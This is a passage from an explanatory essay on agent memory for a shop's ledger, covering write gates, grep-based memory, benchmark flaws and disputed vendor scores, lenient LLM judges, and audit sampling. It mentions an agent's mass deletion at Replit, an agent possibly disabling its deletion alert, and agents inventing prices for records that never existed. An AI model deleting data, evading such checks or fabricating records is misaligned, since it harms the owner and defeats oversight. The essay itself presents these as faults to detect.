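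A larger extraction model, with 35 billion parameters, raised the score to 62% but didn't solve the naming problem. It stored 20,141 facts under 18,050 names, so most updates were added beside the old value instead of replacing it. When Qin and Lu merged similar names more aggressively, the share of outdated answers fell from 20% to 13%, but overall accuracy fell by about four points because the software also merged names that meant different things.

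By contrast, on an artificial stream of facts in fixed sentence patterns, only two of 29 wrong answers to simple questions came from errors in writing. The shop's deliveries are more like that stream than like casual conversation. Suppliers and delivery notes already have numbers, so the model doesn't have to invent names for them. Product names are less consistent, and "blue mugs" and "mug, blue, large" may or may not be the same thing. A table of product codes would let the gate reject any name not in the table.

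No schema anticipates everything. The form for deliveries has no field for damage, so the two chipped mugs from March would have been missing from the ledger even though the owner mentioned them. A free-text field for remarks helps, as long as the software never treats its contents as amounts. Kim and Ailamaki similarly allow notes as commentary but not as results. If the agent omits the remark, the owner's message is still in the raw log.

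### When stricter rules help

A gate can also do harm by rejecting correct changes. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, using simulated projects whose records depend on one another. Suppose the ledger wrongly lists the June mugs at $4.59 but has the correct total of $99.00. An agent notices the mismatch and proposes a total of $91.80. Accepting this change would make the total agree with the price but leave two wrong values instead of one.

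Lin and colleagues compared four rules for accepting a set of proposed changes. "Accept all" checks nothing. "All or nothing" requires every change in the set to pass. "One at a time" checks each change against the values already accepted, and would accept the $91.80. "Inputs first" accepts a change only if everything it depends on also passes, so it would block the new total until somebody fixed the price.

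They first applied the rules to changes that two models had already proposed. Of the 130 sets of changes from DeepSeek Flash, 13 introduced new errors under "accept all", five under "one at a time", and none under the two stricter rules, "inputs first" and "all or nothing". "Inputs first" improved the records in 67 cases. "All or nothing" improved them in only 48, because it rejected good changes along with bad ones. GLM-5.3-Flash's changes introduced no new errors under any rule. For that model, "inputs first" only blocked some correct changes, which raised the average share of wrong items from 1.3% to 1.8%.

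In another experiment, the rules affected what the models saw next. These are the results for DeepSeek Flash over 12 runs.

| Rule | Items wrong at the end | Updates that damaged a correct item |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 4.8% | 3 |
| All or nothing | 19.0% | 0 |
| One at a time | 2.4% | 0 |
| Inputs first | 2.4% | 0 |

The strictest rule protected every correct item but left by far the most old errors in place. The gap between "accept all" and "inputs first" could be due to chance. GLM finished without errors under all four rules, so the checks only added work. An owner can't tell in advance which kind of model the shop has, but can get a clue from the rejected proposals. If the gate keeps rejecting changes that turn out to be right, it is too strict for that model.

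Lin and colleagues also had software apply the projects' rules directly, and it got every item right without calling a model. The shop should therefore use code to compute any value that follows from others, such as an invoice total, instead of having a model propose it and a gate check it.

### Plain files and a search tool

Some researchers think that capable models don't need most of this machinery. *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) argues for ordinary files, which let an agent reach information in one simple way instead of through many different interfaces. It concedes that very large collections need an index.

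The best evidence for this view is in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026). In the paper's system, GrepMem, the harness appends every message and tool result to a plain text file. When the context fills up, the agent continues from a summary and can look up anything else with grep, a search tool that finds or counts the lines matching a pattern. The system uses no embeddings, schemas or extracted facts.

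They tested the open model Qwen3.5-9B, with a window of about 33,000 tokens, on two kinds of stream. The streams ran up to 968,000 tokens, slightly more than the shop's ledger for a year. The model had to recall exact values from one kind and find or count entries in the other, a service log. Before the test, they trained it separately for each method.

| Method | Exact values correct | Log questions correct |
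|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| Memory in the style of MemGPT | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| GrepMem | 97.4% | 95.3% |

GrepMem used 19% more tokens than summaries alone and 71% fewer than the MemGPT-style system. Without the special training, it recalled 93.9% of the values but answered only 75% of the log questions correctly. Larger models would probably do better, but a shop would need them to do much better, because at 97.4% accuracy, 26 of every 1,000 lookups would give the wrong value.

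GrepMem resembles the ledger design in that software writes the log, nobody edits it, and the search tool does the counting. It lacks the schema, the gate and the calculated balance. Grep can find every line that mentions supplier 0417, but the model would have to recognize that entry 5 corrects entry 3 and then add up the amounts. Grep also finds only the words in the pattern, so a search for "mugs" misses a message about "cups".

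Results with plain search depend heavily on the harness. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories. In one harness, accuracy ranged across models from 84% to 93% with grep and from 63% to 84% with embedding search. But when OpenAI's Codex gave GPT-5.4 the grep results in files instead of putting them directly in the context, accuracy fell from 93% to 55%.

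Plain files take almost no work to set up, but the model has to search and interpret them again for every question. The ledger design needs schemas, a gate and someone to handle rejected entries, and extracting facts from free conversation adds more work. Qin and Lu's system used about 157,000 tokens to process a history of 48 conversations, and they estimate that it would take roughly 70 questions to save that many tokens in reading. MemTX used up to 14% more tokens than the other systems.

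A shop can skip much of this setup because ordinary accounting software already has fixed fields, double entry and calculated balances. The agent can propose entries through that software while the harness keeps a searchable text log of everything else. The agent would then get the $97.20 from the ledger and find the note about the chipped mugs in the log.

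## Checking whether the records are still right

A write gate and an append-only ledger keep many errors out, but a wrong price that gets past them looks like a correct one. To judge the records, the shop's owner can look at a memory system's benchmark scores before choosing it and audit the books once the agent is working.

### What the benchmarks ask

The two most quoted benchmarks consist of questions about old conversations. LoCoMo has ten long conversations and 1,986 questions, 446 of which can't be answered from the conversations. LongMemEval-S, the usual version of LongMemEval, has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 40 to 60 chats between a user and an assistant. Some questions are about facts that changed, and 30 have no answer in the history.

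Other benchmarks test memory more broadly. MemoryAgentBench tests retrieval, learning during use, understanding of long texts and selective forgetting (ignoring facts that later ones have replaced). *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) uses records of web agents' work that exceed 100 million tokens, more than ten times as long as BEAM's longest histories. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) presents MERIT, which checks the final state of a simulated world after the agent has acted instead of grading its answers, much as an owner might check whether the agent paid the right invoice.

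Scores on the two older benchmarks, LongMemEval and LoCoMo, are now close to the maximum. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports 479 and 475 correct answers out of 500 in two runs of LongMemEval-S. On LongMemEval, *EnSIMem* (2026) reports 92.8% and Mem0 reports 93.4%. Mem0 also reports 91.6% on LoCoMo. It scores lower on BEAM, a harder benchmark, with 64.1 at one million tokens and 48.6 at ten million.

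### Right answers from damaged stores

LongMemEval-S asks only one question per history, so a system could garble every stored record that the question doesn't depend on and still get full marks. A score of 95% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the stored records are intact.

Even when an agent can recall a fact's value, it may not be able to say how that value changed. In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked about the same facts in several ways as the history grew. They took 835 facts and false distractors from HaluMem's data, and for the real facts they asked for the current value, an earlier value and how the value had changed. At the last two checkpoints, a search system called HippoRAG-v2 had the best scores on current values (45.4%) and earlier values (50.9%), but it described only 13.4% of the changes correctly. None of the 13 systems in the main comparison reached 20%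 on changes. At the shop, an agent could correctly give a mug's price as $4.95 but be unable to explain how it changed from $4.80. The scoring accepts answers that get the gist right, so an exact check would probably be stricter.

A model can also answer correctly without being given the evidence. *MemForest* (2026) checked whether the text given to the model supported its answers. For three systems, including Mem0, the check found no support for 29% to 37% of the correct answers. The checker may have flagged some of these by mistake, but it flagged only 5% to 12% of correct answers for the other systems.

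A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the store is damaged. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that many benchmark questions need reasoning as well as memory, such as one about what two people have in common. *EvalMem* (2026) examined storage, search and answering separately in seven memory systems. On LoCoMo, it found that search faults led to wrong answers on 22.1% of all questions, storage faults on 7.7% and answering faults on 6.5%, with some overlap. In *Ground Truth First*, by contrast, 79% of wrong answers involved a fact that the system had stored poorly. But the same model graded the stores and the answers, which could exaggerate the link.

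Inspecting the store directly avoids this guesswork. *MemAudit* (2026) gives each simulated user a hidden profile, lets an agent help the user with a series of tasks, and tries to reconstruct the profile from what the agent saved. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) inspected the stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Hermes still held the outdated value in 27% to 47% of cases where the user had revised something. OpenJarvis kept the limits on only 4% to 11% of the stored proposals that had them. If the owner agrees to a discount "for June only", an entry that omits the limit is worse than no entry because the agent could keep offering the discount after June.

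The inspector's search also has to be thorough. *EvalMem* found that an ordinary search using only the question missed 29.8% of the facts known to be in the store, while a search that also used the original passage missed 4.4%. An inspector using the ordinary search would wrongly report hundreds of every thousand entries as missing. The shop can avoid most of these errors if it looks up entries by supplier and delivery note number.

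### Faulty answer keys and disputed scores

Benchmarks contain errors too. Penfield Labs, in *We audited LoCoMo*, found that the answer key was wrong for 99 of 1,540 questions (6.4%). (Most published scores leave out the 446 questions without an answer.) One answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a picture of a red sports car. The model name comes from the search terms annotators used to find the picture. Another 24 answers credit the wrong speaker. *LazyMem* (2026) reports 19 faulty answers in a set of 314 LoCoMo questions, also about 6%.

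By Penfield Labs' count, only 1,441 questions have a correct official answer, so a perfect system would score about 93.6%. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* reports that Zep scored 94.7%, which is about 1,458 answers marked correct. If the audit is right, Zep got credit on at least 17 questions whose official answer is wrong.

Zep and Mem0 have argued about Zep's LoCoMo score since Mem0's 2025 paper reported it as 65.99%. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* replied that Mem0 had set up the test incorrectly, for example by labelling both speakers as the user. According to the software company Atlan, Zep first claimed 84%, Mem0 recalculated this as 58.44%, and Zep then settled on 75.14%. Zep acknowledges an error in its first calculation.

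Atlan reports that Mem0 objected to how Zep handled the unanswerable questions. The gap between 84% and 58.44% is about 394 answers out of 1,540. Zep could have reached the higher figure by counting correct refusals on the 446 unanswerable questions as correct answers while leaving those questions out of the total. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that a LoCoMo script distributed with Mem0's code marks every reply to the unanswerable questions wrong, even correct refusals.

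Zep's rise to 94.7% probably reflects both a better product and different test conditions. Zep says on its current page that it used the same prompts and judge for both companies, but its figures for Mem0 (91.6% and 6,956 tokens per question) match Mem0's published figures exactly, so Zep may have copied them instead of running its own test of Mem0. Mem0 compares its 93.4% on LongMemEval with 71.2% for Zep, but concedes that the conditions weren't identical.

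Chanhnourack found similar problems in other LongMemEval scores. One company's 94.87% was an average over question categories, but its system answered 468 of the 500 questions correctly, or 93.6%. A claim of 481 correct answers came from an easier version of the test, which includes only the chats that contain the evidence, about two per question.

Even in a fair comparison, the difference between two scores can be too small to show which system is better. When the same judge model regraded Chanhnourack's first set of answers, three verdicts changed and the total fell from 479 to 478. The best earlier result that Chanhnourack considers comparable was also 478, so regrading alone erased the one-answer lead. Changing the answering model had a far larger effect, with scores ranging from 93 to 479 on the same search results. Chanhnourack's company makes the system, and all 500 questions were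 used to develop it, so even the two-run result may be higher than it would be on new questions.

### How judges and similarity scores miss small errors

On LoCoMo, a model usually judges whether an answer is correct, and its instructions are lenient. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. Penfield Labs wrote vague, deliberately wrong answers on the right topic for all 1,540 questions, and the judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. A vague answer like "0417 charged the usual price" could therefore pass when the correct answer is $4.80.

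People and model judges also disagree about partly correct answers. In *A-TMA* (2026), a person and a model graded 50 LoCoMo answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and agreed on 72%. Many of the disagreements were over relative dates or answers that left out a necessary qualifier.

Laban and colleagues tested how well general measures detect damage to documents. They rescored 9,851 of the edited documents from DELEGATE-52 by counting changed characters, counting shared words, comparing embeddings and asking models to judge. They then compared the results with the scores from their specialized programs. The best general method, using GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variance in the specialized scores.

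That figure applies to the harder half of the sample, where the edited document was within 20% of the original's length. The rank correlation between GPT-5.4's scores and the specialized ones was 0.474 in that half, or about 0.22 when squared. On the full sample it was 0.634, or about 0.40 when squared, because any method can detect that a document has lost half its text. The harder half is more relevant to the shop because a wrong digit doesn't change a ledger's length.

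Among the general methods, measures based on characters or words penalized harmless rewording, while embeddings and model judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. A day's 50 entries at the shop total about 10,000 characters. If the agent changes one price from $4.80 to $4.08, 99.98% of the characters stay the same. Reformatting all 50 dates would change far more characters but do no harm. A program that compares the fields of each entry would ignore the new date format and report the one wrong price.

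### Five checks for a live ledger

The most direct check compares entries with the raw log. When a supplier emails a delivery note, code can compare every field with the ledger overnight. It can also search the log for messages that led to no entry. A person or a second model has to interpret chat messages and photographs, and a second model should only flag problems rather than correct them. In one of Chanhnourack's tests, a model that reviewed draft answers fixed three wrong ones but made 11 of 58 correct ones wrong.

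The log contains only what reached the agent, so the owner also needs to reconcile the ledger with an outside source, such as a bank statement, a stock count or a supplier's statement. Suppose supplier 0417's statement for June shows a debt of $87.60, while the ledger shows $97.20. The ledger still balances. The $9.60 difference is the price of two mugs at $4.80 each, because the supplier credited the shop for the chipped mugs from March and nobody told the agent. Reconciliation can miss errors that cancel out. If the agent books a delivery from 0417 under 0471, the total debt to all suppliers is still correct, and only the individual suppliers' statements reveal the mistake.

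The owner can test the agent by planting records whose contents the owner already knows. For example, the owner can send delivery notes from an invented supplier, leave that supplier out of all reports, and check months later whether the entries still exist and are unchanged. The owner can also ask about a delivery note that never existed, and if the agent gives a price for it, the agent has made the price up. A few dozen planted records can expose a common fault but will usually miss a rare one.

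Hashes show whether stored text has changed. Each night, software computes a hash of every new entry, saves it where the agent can't write, and checks the old entries against their saved hashes. This catches later changes, but not a price that was already wrong when the agent saved it. Chaining the hashes, so that each depends on the one before, doesn't reveal whether the latest entries have been removed, because the links between the remaining entries stay intact. The owner should therefore also keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else.

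Finally, software can compare today's list of entry numbers with yesterday's and alert the owner if an entry is missing without a recorded request to delete it. This check takes little compute and would quickly expose a mass deletion like the one at Replit, as long as the agent can't turn off the alert or edit the old list.

| Check | Paraphrase drift | Hallucinated recall | Silent overwrite | Omission |
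|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the raw log | Yes | Only if it covers the agent's answers too | Yes | Yes, if the check starts from the log and the fact reached the agent |
| Reconcile with an outside source | Only if a compared value changes | No | Only if a compared value changes | Yes, if the outside source includes the event |
| Planted records | In the planted records | Yes, for the questions asked | In the planted records | For the planted documents |
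| Hashes | Yes, in saved entries | No | Yes | No |
| Deletion alerts | No | No | Only if the whole entry disappears | No |

No single check covers all four faults. Hash checks and deletion alerts can run automatically every night, and the owner can reconcile the books monthly. Comparing entries with photographs, paper notes and chats takes much longer, so the owner will probably check only a sample.

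### How many entries to check

Let p be the share of entries that are wrong. An entry picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, so n such entries are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the owner needs a sample so large that it would come out clean only 5% of the time if the rate really were p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

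For an error rate of 0.1%, or about 18 wrong entries a year, this gives

n = −2.9957 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2

so the owner has to check 2,995 entries, or about 3,000, without finding an error. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the shortcut n ≈ 3/p.

| Error rate to rule out | Wrong entries a year | Entries to check without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 90 | 598 |
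| 0.1% | 18 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 2 | 29,956 |

The formula assumes the ledger is much larger than the sample. If the owner samples a finished year of 18,000 entries without repeats, about 2,760 entries are enough to rule out 18 errors. The sample size in the last row is larger than a whole year of entries, so the owner would have to check them all.

At a minute each, 3,000 checks take 50 hours. If the owner finds no errors, there could still be up to about 17 wrong entries a year, and finding a single error would raise that limit to about 28. The result applies only to the period the owner sampled, and the error rate may differ after a change of model or prompt.

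Small samples are easy to misread. If 18 of the year's entries are wrong, a check of 50 has a 95% chance of finding none of them. Chanhnourack ran into this problem when testing a new setup for the answering model. The new setup gave no wrong answers in a check of 60 questions that the old one had answered correctly, but it scored 461 instead of 476 in the full test. It got about 3.4% of the previously correct answers wrong, so a check of 60 had about a 13% chance (0.966^60) of missing the problem.

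The shop can reduce the work by having code check every entry that has a written source, so the owner samples only the rest. If 3,000 entries a year come from photographs or speech, the owner can check 299 of them to rule out a 1% error rate, or 30 wrong entries, in that group.

Checking existing entries doesn't reveal omissions. If an agent fails to enter 18 deliveries but records the other 18,000 correctly, the owner could check every entry in the ledger and find no mistake, because the missing deliveries have no entries to check.

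To find omissions, the owner has to pick source records at random, such as delivery notes, bank transactions, till receipts or chat messages, and look for the matching entry in the ledger. The same formula applies, with p as the share of events that the agent failed to record, so 2,995 documents that all have an entry would rule out an omission rate of 0.1%. Auditors call this tracing, and they call the reverse check, from ledger to source, vouching. The owner needs both, because tracing can't find invented entries, which have no source document.

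Tracing also depends on a complete set of documents. If a driver leaves a box of mugs at the back door and the delivery note is lost, neither the file of notes nor the raw log will have a record of the delivery. The owner can still discover the delivery by counting the mugs on the shelf or reading the supplier's next statement.
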